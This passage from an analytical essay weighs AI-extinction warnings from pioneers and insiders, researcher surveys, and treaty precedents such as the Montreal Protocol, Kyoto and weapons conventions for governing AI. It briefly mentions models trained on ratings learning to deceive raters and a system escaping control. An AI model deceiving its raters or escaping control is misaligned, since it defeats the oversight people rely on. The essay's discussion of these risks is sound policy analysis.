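*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that colleagues quickly confirmed the second claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees worry more. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon, agreed with him in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Hubinger and Marks spoke up without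 leaving, which partially answers Bengio's letter.

| | Helped create the hazard? | Basis of the public position | Could a measurement refute it? | Cost and gain | Agreement among peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland and Molina | No | Their own published finding | Yes | Attacks and lost invitations; a Nobel Prize | Academy endorsed the theory within about two years |
| Hansen | No | His own published finding | Yes | Official pressure, arrests; fame | Wide on warming, less on his certainty |
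| Schneider | No | His own research and other people's | Yes | Hostile misquotation; influence | Wide |
| Solomon | No | Her own finding on ozone; assessments on climate | Yes | Little cost; many honours | Wide |
| Hinton | Yes | Judgment | In part | Left Google; more fame | Divided |
| Bengio | Yes | Judgment, informed by assessments | In part | Little visible cost; funding for LawZero | Divided |
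| Russell | Indirectly, as a teacher | A proof, plus judgment | The proof no, its relevance to real AI yes | Little visible cost; prominence | Divided |
| Christiano | Yes | Judgment, partly from his own research | Weakly, by 2029 | Little visible cost; a large audience | Few share his call to stop algorithm work |
| Coxon | In a small way | Inside knowledge, plus judgment | What staff believe, yes | Gave up his job; publicity | Senior colleagues agreed |
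| LeCun | Yes | Judgment | In part | Criticism; prominence | Most give higher odds |

### What AI researchers think

Two large surveys seem to disagree about how far other researchers share these fears. The more recent, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), analysed answers from 4,260 researchers. When asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Of those asked to compare AI's benefits with its risks, 87% thought the benefits were at least as large.

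The older survey is still the standard source for the odds of extinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported on a survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023. In one version of their question, they asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

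These results are compatible, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Both surveys are out of date. O'Donovan's team ran the newer one in June and July 2024, two years before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisers of the older survey repeated it in 2024, but researchers still rely on the 2023 results. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for example, compares the 2023 results with the answers of 241 AI models. Those models learned from what people have written, so their answers are hardly independent.

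O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they could foresee the future, and hides how uncertain they are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The organisers reply in their *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey reached the end.

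They also complain that the newer survey had a response rate of only 4%, against 15% for theirs. O'Donovan's team report 7.6%. Both figures for the newer survey are correct, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started it and 4.3% gave answers that the team analysed.

The 5% median doesn't seem to result from worried researchers being more likely to respond, because respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median. But this also suggests that many people use "5%" to mean small but not zero. Even so, LeCun's figure is 500 times lower than the median, and an estimate of 50% within three years is far above it.

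### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Rowland's colleagues stopped inviting him, but the public may be more forgiving of scientists who advocate. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017) by showing 1,235 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts. In the mildest, he reported a new measurement of carbon dioxide. In three others, he described the dangers, discussed possible solutions, or urged people to act. In the last two, he argued for a particular policy, either limits on emissions from coal power stations or more nuclear power.

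Only the post about nuclear power clearly reduced the scientist's credibility, and none of the posts reduced trust in climate scientists generally. Readers apparently minded which policy he advocated more than that he advocated one. This is relevant to Hansen, who has long campaigned for nuclear power. But people may react differently to someone who has campaigned for decades than to a single post by a stranger.

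Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was fairly high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About half (49%) thought scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 52% wanted them more involved in policymaking. Roughly a quarter disagreed. These answers are about advocacy in general, and people may react differently when a scientist supports a policy they dislike.

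Studies of AI warnings have mostly looked at the message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This counts against the common complaint that people like Hinton distract the public from problems such as bias and misinformation.

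*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard. Before anyone had spoken, the average listener put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, so the survey can't show how a warning affects people who aren't already alarmed. Neither study compared the same warning from different speakers, so neither shows whether people believe a pioneer more readily than anyone else.

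### How much weight a pioneer's warning deserves

The case for giving pioneers' views extra weight is partly that they understand how the systems work and partly that some of them speak against their own interests. Anyone would expect a chemical company to call its own product harmless. But Hinton left a senior job at Google, and he and Bengio both concluded that the work that made them famous might be a terrible mistake, which people don't usually do without a reason.

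But building a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do to the world. In 2016 Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Five years later many hospitals were short of radiologists. LeCun has underestimated AI. In 2022 he said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

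O'Donovan and colleagues add two general reasons for caution, which apply to LeCun as much as to Bengio. Research on earlier technologies suggests that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed, and people with political or financial stakes in it are poor judges of it.

Pioneers' opinions aren't independent of each other either. Hinton adjusts his estimate to account for his colleagues' estimates, and Bengio came to accept arguments that others had made years before. In October 2026, both signed a statement with about 400 other scientists calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Because the pioneers influence each other, a reader shouldn't count every signature on such a statement as separate evidence.

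There is a little direct evidence on whether specialists forecast AI better than other people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. The experts also put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts did better, but they too had thought it unlikely, and a mathematics result is much easier to predict than extinction.

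A warning from Hinton or Bengio is good evidence that someone can understand AI thoroughly and still fear it, which refutes the claim that only outsiders worry about extinction. But it is weak evidence about how likely extinction is, particularly when a speaker cites those two and leaves out Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and disagrees with their warnings.

A pioneer's reputation should matter less when the reasons for a claim are public. Other people can check Russell's proof, or test whether models trained on ratings learn to deceive the raters, without relying on anyone's reputation, just as chemists could test Molina and Rowland's theory. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, the evidence is private and outsiders can't easily check it, so his authority counts for more, and his position at the company is a good reason to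 believe him.

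## Ozone as the success, climate as the failure: how the cases are selected

In many appeals for AI rules, speakers use the Montreal Protocol to show that governments can agree, and climate change to show what happens when they wait. They choose these cases much as they choose which experts to mention, for example by naming Hinton and Bengio but leaving out LeCun.

An argument for acting now has to show that agreement is possible and that delay is dangerous, and it can cite ozone for the first and climate for the second without contradiction. But if ozone had gone badly and climate well, the same people could have made the same argument, using climate to show that agreement is possible and ozone to show that delay is dangerous. The pair is therefore weaker evidence for acting on AI than it seems.

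On Sunstein's figures, the United States stood to gain far more than it spent under the ozone treaty and to lose heavily under Kyoto. That could explain much of the difference in outcome, even if political will was the same. Some people attribute the difference to speed or political will because the two issues came up in the same decade, before many of the same diplomats, but those similarities don't make the cases a controlled experiment.

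### Has climate policy failed?

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the newest UN Emissions Gap Report. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since then. At those rates, emissions in 2025 were about 65% above their 1990 level. Countries have phased out nearly all ozone-depleting chemicals over the same period, so the usual labels of ozone as the success and climate as the failure are right if success means less pollution.

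Governments are also missing the target they set in Paris. UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will pass 1.5°C. In the best scenario still possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then slowly declines, but that would require emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Countries' current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

The slower growth since 2015 still matters. At the pre-2015 rate, emissions in 2025 would have been about 64 billion tonnes, which exceeds the actual figure by close to what the United States emits in a year. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, reports that emissions fell in 63 countries over the past decade, by 1.8 billion tonnes in total, and rose in 124 others by 7.2 billion tonnes.

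Forecasts of warming have improved more than emissions have.

| Published | Assumption | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2014 (scenarios mostly from around 2010) | No further climate policy | 3.7 to 4.8°C |
| UNEP, 2015 | Countries keep their pledges | 3 to 3.5°C |
| UNEP, 2024 | Current policies | 3.1°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | Current policies | 2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | Current policies | 2.8°C |
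| UNEP, 2026 | Countries keep their pledges | 2.6°C |

The 2026 figures come from Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Since about 2010, the forecast for a world that adds no new policies has fallen by roughly one to two degrees. Some of that fall is unrelated to policy. Several of the old scenarios assumed far more coal than anyone was likely to burn, and *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes in method. Forecasts can also rise. This year's forecast for a world in which countries keep their pledges is slightly higher than the 2025 forecast of 2.3 to 2.5°C.

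It is harder to judge how much credit the treaties deserve. According to Carbon Brief, UNEP said in 2025 that the Paris Agreement had played a "pivotal" role in lowering the forecasts, but UNEP is a UN body and so not a neutral judge of UN diplomacy. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, mostly because German subsidies had created a market and Chinese factories then competed to supply it, neither of which was required by a treaty.

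Climate policy has failed to meet its own goals, but it has probably done a fair amount of good compared with no policy. Which of these matters for AI depends on whether partial restraint helps. Each tenth of a degree of warming that countries prevent reduces the damage, so a weak climate treaty is much better than none. If the danger from AI is a single system that escapes control, an agreement that restrains most developers but misses one may achieve much less.

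The climate record gives good evidence that delay makes warming harder to limit. In 2019, limiting warming to 1.5°C with almost no overshoot required emissions to fall by 5.0% a year until 2030. Today even the scenario with a larger overshoot requires cuts of 5.7% a year. The required cuts get steeper because carbon dioxide accumulates, so the evidence applies only to AI dangers that also build up while governments wait.

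### Climate summits and AI summits

*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) uses only the climate case. Jared Perlo, a policy analyst who has worked at the French Center for AI Safety, compares the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 with the UN's yearly climate conferences. The first climate conference, held in Berlin in 1995, led to binding targets in Kyoto two years later, although scientists had not yet reached a strong consensus. Governments did not adopt the Paris Agreement until the 21st conference, and its emission targets are not binding. Perlo concludes that governments should start serious talks on binding AI rules at the next summit and have draft text ready in case the dangers become concrete.

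Perlo's essay is too hard on Kyoto in saying that many countries fell short of their targets. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, complied, nine of them using credits for emissions cuts in other countries. The collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe after 1990 had made this much easier, but Nada Maamoun estimated in 2019 that the treaty lowered its members' emissions by about 7%.

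Kyoto's bigger problem was its narrow coverage. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and China and India had no targets, so by 2010 the binding limits applied to only about a quarter of world emissions. This complicates Perlo's lesson, because Kyoto already had the qualities Perlo wants in an AI agreement. It was binding, and governments negotiated it before the science was settled. Perlo recognizes that the largest emitters were missing, and blames negotiators who misjudged what American politicians would ratify.

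Perlo also admits that the analogy is imperfect. The quarrel over whether China counts as a developing country never had the national security stakes of the AI race, and a few countries control most advanced computing power, whereas every large economy emits carbon dioxide. The concentration of computing power should make an AI agreement easier, since fewer governments have to sign, but the security stakes make it harder for those same governments to agree.

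The summits have since moved more toward voluntary promises than toward a treaty. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Perlo's former colleagues at the French Center for AI Safety said the call lacked teeth.

A discouraging parallel from health policy is the voluntary code on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad, which the World Health Organization's members adopted in 2010. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that four years later, most of the officials and other experts questioned in four rich countries said the code had not directly led to any significant policy change. This is only one case, so it is no stronger as proof than a single successful treaty, and it would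 be better to look at more cases.

### Cases that speakers rarely mention

Europe's agreement on acid rain resembles the Montreal Protocol less than the fall in emissions suggests. Sulphur dioxide from power stations drifts across borders and comes down as acid, and in 1985 a group of European governments agreed to cut their emissions by 30%. European emissions have since fallen by more than 80%, but when Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova tested the agreement statistically in 2005, they found no discernible effect. Most of the countries that joined would have made the cuts anyway. Britain refused to join, and its emissions also fell as it replaced coal with gas.

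Leaded petrol has a closer connection with CFCs, because the American chemist Thomas Midgley helped to invent both. After several refinery workers died in 1924, health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would spread lead through cities. Companies kept selling the fuel, and American regulators began to phase it out only in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. No global treaty was necessary, because lead does most of its harm near the road and each country gained from a ban whatever its neighbours did. A writer warning about AI risk could accurately cite the case either as a worldwide success or as a case of governments ignoring a warning for fifty years.

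The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that stay in the environment for years and build up in animals and people. It began with twelve, including the pesticide DDT and industrial oils known as PCBs. Most rich countries had already banned these in the 1970s and 1980s, and the United States has never ratified the treaty. Some countries still spray DDT against malaria, and large amounts of PCBs remain in old electrical equipment. The treaty mainly extended existing bans to more of the world, which was useful but different from what AI risk proponents want.

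The weapons treaties are a closer model for AI in one important way, because a country that cheats can gain power over those that comply. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its germ weapons programme in the years it signed and ratified the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, some American scientists found the story plausible, and nobody had the right to inspect the plant. Russia's president admitted the truth in 1992. Governments still find the convention hard to strengthen. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* predicts that they would struggle to agree even on a duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

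The nuclear record is better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, while North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. Countries with no interest in the bomb have the least reason to stay out of the treaty, which makes it look more effective than it is. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in 2016 and still found that membership made countries less likely to seek nuclear weapons. American protection of allies such as West Germany and Japan presumably also helped.

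| | Was a substitute available? | Could other countries detect cheating? | Could a cheat gain power over rivals? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, for most uses | Yes, though slowly | No | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Acid rain | Yes | Yes | No | Very large cuts, mostly for other reasons |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes | No | Gone from cars, without a treaty |
| Persistent pollutants | For most uses | In part | No | Mostly phased out, with stocks left over |
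| Climate | In part, and improving | Mostly | A little, through cheaper energy | Emissions up, forecasts down |
| Biological weapons | Other weapons | No | Yes | One enormous violation |
| Nuclear weapons | An ally's protection, for some | In part | Yes | Nine armed states |
| Frontier AI | For some uses | In part | Probably | Not yet known |

Seven past cases are too few to test three conditions, and someone who wanted a different pattern could get one by choosing different columns. Still, pollution problems with cheap substitutes mostly ended well, sometimes with little help from a treaty, so the ozone treaty's success was not a fluke within that group. AI differs from those problems in the features that seem to have made them easy to solve.

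Political scientists make a related distinction between "benign" problems, where the parties want the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, reports that some scholars consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community, which met its targets quickly. Their example of a malign problem is salt in rivers, where upstream countries cause pollution that harms those downstream. But European governments resisted deep cuts in CFCs in 1987, and the problem became benign for them only later, once their companies had substitutes to sell. Labels that researchers apply after the event are of limited use for predicting the course of an AI negotiation, since interests can change while it is under way.

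### What treaties usually achieve

The broadest evidence on treaties comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (PNAS, 2022). It reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. The title gives the main finding, but treaties on trade and finance were the exception and consistently had their intended effects.

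The team found that an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that could make treaties on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects work better. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* applies this finding to proposals for sharing vaccines and expresses doubt that a treaty without enforcement would do much.

This kind of study is a good remedy for hand-picked cases because the researchers commit to their comparisons before they know the results. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, an earlier protocol for such a review, lists the planned comparisons by policy field and by strength of enforcement, so the team can't later pick whichever one gives the most striking result.

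The Montreal Protocol fits the finding well, since its members enforced it through trade. But this kind of research could easily underestimate the effect of such a treaty. Most of these studies compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that didn't, or a country's record before and after joining. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the substitutes it helped create were available to non-members too. With no unaffected countries for comparison, even an enormous effect could be very hard to detect.

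The result on enforcement is hard to interpret because governments may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already mean to keep. If so, adding penalties to an AI treaty would help less than the statistics suggest, or would simply keep reluctant governments from joining. For AI risk proponents, the finding is discouraging about treaties in general, but it is fairly useful for drafting one because it counts heavily against a treaty that consists only of promises.

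### How much should one success count?

A simple calculation shows what Montreal can add to a record like this. Suppose somebody believes that 20% of ambitious treaties achieve their aims. That is the base rate, b. Suppose also that they trust it as much as if they had watched m treaties themselves. After they learn of one more success, their estimate for the next treaty becomes

(m × b + 1) / (m + 1)

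If the base rate rests on twenty comparable treaties, four of which succeeded, adding one more success raises it only from 20% to 24% (five out of twenty-one).

The result is very different if the next treaty shares the conditions that made the first one work. The general record is then a poor guide, because most treaties in it lacked those conditions. The person might still start at 20%, for lack of anything better, but give that figure only as much weight as two observed cases. One success then raises the estimate to 1.4 out of 3, or 47%.

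| Weight of the base rate (m) | Before | After one success | After one success and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases | 20% | 24% | 23% |
| 5 cases | 20% | 33% | 29% |
| 2 cases | 20% | 47% | 35% |

The last column is for a speaker who cites both climate and ozone. If both cases resembled the AI case, citing Kyoto would bring the estimate back down. Speakers avoid this by using climate only as evidence about delay, although it is also evidence about whether agreements work.

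Nobody knows whether an AI treaty would share Montreal's enabling conditions. If there is one chance in four that it would, the estimate is

0.25 × 47% + 0.75 × 24% ≈ 30%

Most of the disagreement about the precedent is about that one chance in four. Someone who thinks that AI has no substitute and that cheaters would gain a military lead will put it much lower. All the numbers here are invented. Anyone who already counted Montreal when estimating the base rate should not count it again.

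The calculation also assumes that the listener came across the success by chance, but a campaigner goes looking for one. If one treaty in five succeeds, a person who searches through twenty has a 99% chance of finding at least one success. If only one in twenty succeeds, the chance is still 64%. A speaker's ability to name a successful treaty is therefore almost no evidence about how often treaties succeed, and listeners learn more from how the speaker chose the example.

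### The critics' precedents

People who think the alarm about AI is exaggerated also often cite climate change as a precedent. The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) makes the comparison in its title. Citing the BBC, Sinclair (2026) reports in *Good News! AI Dangers are a Hoax, Like Climate Change!* that in September President Trump likened warnings about AI to what he calls the "Global Warming Scam".

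Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, makes a much more careful version of the argument. *How to Worry About AI* (Welborn, 2026) reproduces the opening of Cass's essay from that month. Cass finds the echoes of 2015 "eerie". That year a president called climate change the greatest threat to future generations, a pope issued an encyclical on it, and diplomats gathered in Paris to save the planet. Now there is a papal encyclical on AI, with the same calls for global coordination and the same worry about whether China can be trusted. Cass says that neither risk is a hoax. He objects to the fight between catastrophists and the complacent, which he thinks leaves too little room for the practical measures by which people usually muddle through.

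The test applied to Montreal also applies to Cass's comparison. The similarities Cass cites are mostly features of the debate, such as speeches, summits and encyclicals. They would be evidence about AI only if loud alarm usually went with exaggerated danger. Ozone doesn't fit that pattern well, because Sherwood Rowland raised the alarm early and the chemistry turned out worse than he had calculated.

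It is also too early to call climate change a false alarm. In *Surely Climate Catastrophists Have a Better Argument Than This*, Cass accepted the IPCC's science and assumed 3 to 4°C of warming this century, but denied that this would be a catastrophe. Most of the century is still to come. The latest forecast is below his range, which favors his view that people cope. But some of the improvement came from policies that alarmed people had demanded, so their alarm may have helped prevent some of the warming they predicted.

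Cass worries openly that he may habitually explain away every predicted cataclysm, which would serve him badly if one were really coming. Few people on either side of the argument are so frank about this. His advice to muddle through is sensible for dangers that leave time to notice and correct mistakes. His opponents mainly dispute whether AI will leave that time, and the 2015 climate summit provides no evidence on that question.

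*Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), a December guest post on the climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That?, uses the comparison differently. It argues that national interests push governments beyond the scientific assessments, towards alarm on climate and dismissal on AI. National interest is a reasonable explanation for much of this. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, is wary of AI rules, while Australia, which has none, is planning heavy penalties. The claimed contrast between the two risks fits less well, because the American government currently dismisses both. Governments that exaggerated the danger of climate change would presumably also have adopted policies that led to less than 2.8°C of warming.

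Even a complete explanation of governments' motives wouldn't show how large either danger is. A country with a selfish reason to play down a risk may still be right that the risk is small. Contributors to Watts Up With That? also disagree about AI. Six weeks earlier, the site had published another guest post, whose writer called it "crazy" to fund a push for global AI governance.

### Failed predictions of doom

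In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington lists past panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong", and treats fear of AI as one more. The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, but obesity followed. Writers in the 1970s thought the earth couldn't support four billion people, but it now supports eight billion. The list also includes peak oil and the energy crisis.

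One of Lewis's examples is mistaken, because the prediction he disputes was close to the truth. He cites a pundit who predicted in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, and answers that Covid-19 killed seven million in three years. That is roughly the number of deaths governments officially recorded. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some later estimates for the whole pandemic exceed 25 million.

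The list also leaves out warnings that came true. Any fair count of scientists' alarms would include asbestos, tobacco, leaded petrol and CFCs, and would therefore support a claim about only some warnings, not all of them. Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he regards as the only existential risk that technology has ever posed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how people between the world wars correctly reasoned that weapons would become more and more destructive, and concluded that this would eventually end civilisation. In 1938, seven years before Hiroshima, a critic could have counted their fear among the failed predictions of doom.

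Nobody could ever compile a list of predictions of human extinction that included a correct one, because nobody would be left to compile it. People would see only failed predictions whether such predictions were worthless or merely premature, so these failures are less informative than failed predictions about, say, oil prices. Lewis's list is more informative about lesser disasters, since people would survive to record the correct forecasts.

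*Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026) offers a broader reassurance, that technology has historically made lives better. This is plainly true on average, but the average includes products that governments later had to ban, and any particular product could be one of them.

### Counting the false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to check how common false alarms are. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a risk that turned out to be minor or nonexistent. They found 88 such claims, but the evidence supported only four, including the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976 and warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. In most of the others, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled,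 or governments had never regulated the risk.

The result is striking, but it doesn't refute Lewis. The study concerns regulations, whereas most of his examples are predictions that never led to regulation. The three researchers also set a demanding standard for calling an alarm false. A case with unsettled science counts neither for nor against precaution under their method.

Supporters of precaution have selected cases too. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the best-known collection of its kind, covers fourteen hazards, among them radiation, asbestos and CFCs. The first volume, from 2001, had almost nothing on warnings that turned out to be wrong, and the agency later acknowledged the gap. The second volume therefore opens its case studies with Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, but most of the cases in both volumes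 are warnings that governments ignored.

| | The danger was real | The danger was small or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Governments acted | CFCs after 1987 | Swine flu, 1976 |
| Governments did little | Asbestos and leaded petrol, for decades | Many forgotten warnings |

People who warn about AI risk cite past warnings that proved correct, while their critics cite ones that proved false. Estimating how often warnings are correct would require a count of both kinds, including those governments acted on and those they ignored. Nobody has that count, because people soon forget false warnings that governments ignored. A search through history for ignored warnings will therefore mostly find the ones that came true.

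Some cases can't be confidently classed as successes or failures. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might have misread the date, and very little went wrong when the date changed. Programmers say the repairs worked, but sceptics reply that countries that had spent far less also had few problems. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, people will probably argue in the same way about whether the restrictions prevented one, with even less chance of settling it.

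### When one case is enough

The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample to the claim that governments never agree in time. Critics can likewise cite one famous failed forecast against the claim that so many experts can't be wrong.

A single case can also be a fair source of ideas. A drafter who copies the Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits has to show only that the procedure worked and would suit AI, not that treaties usually succeed. Failures can be as useful as successes, and the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections may be the most useful detail in any of these treaties.

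A single case can support a claim about what will probably happen if the speaker chose it for its conditions and not for its result. A speaker could list the features of the AI problem that seem to matter, such as few producers, military value and no general substitute, and then ask which past problems had most of them. Someone who did this honestly would spend more time on nuclear weapons than on ozone-depleting refrigerants. A critic could similarly collect warnings that came from a technology's own builders and concerned behaviour already visible in tests, and then check how many proved false. Lewis's list of famines and oil shortages contains hardly any such warnings.
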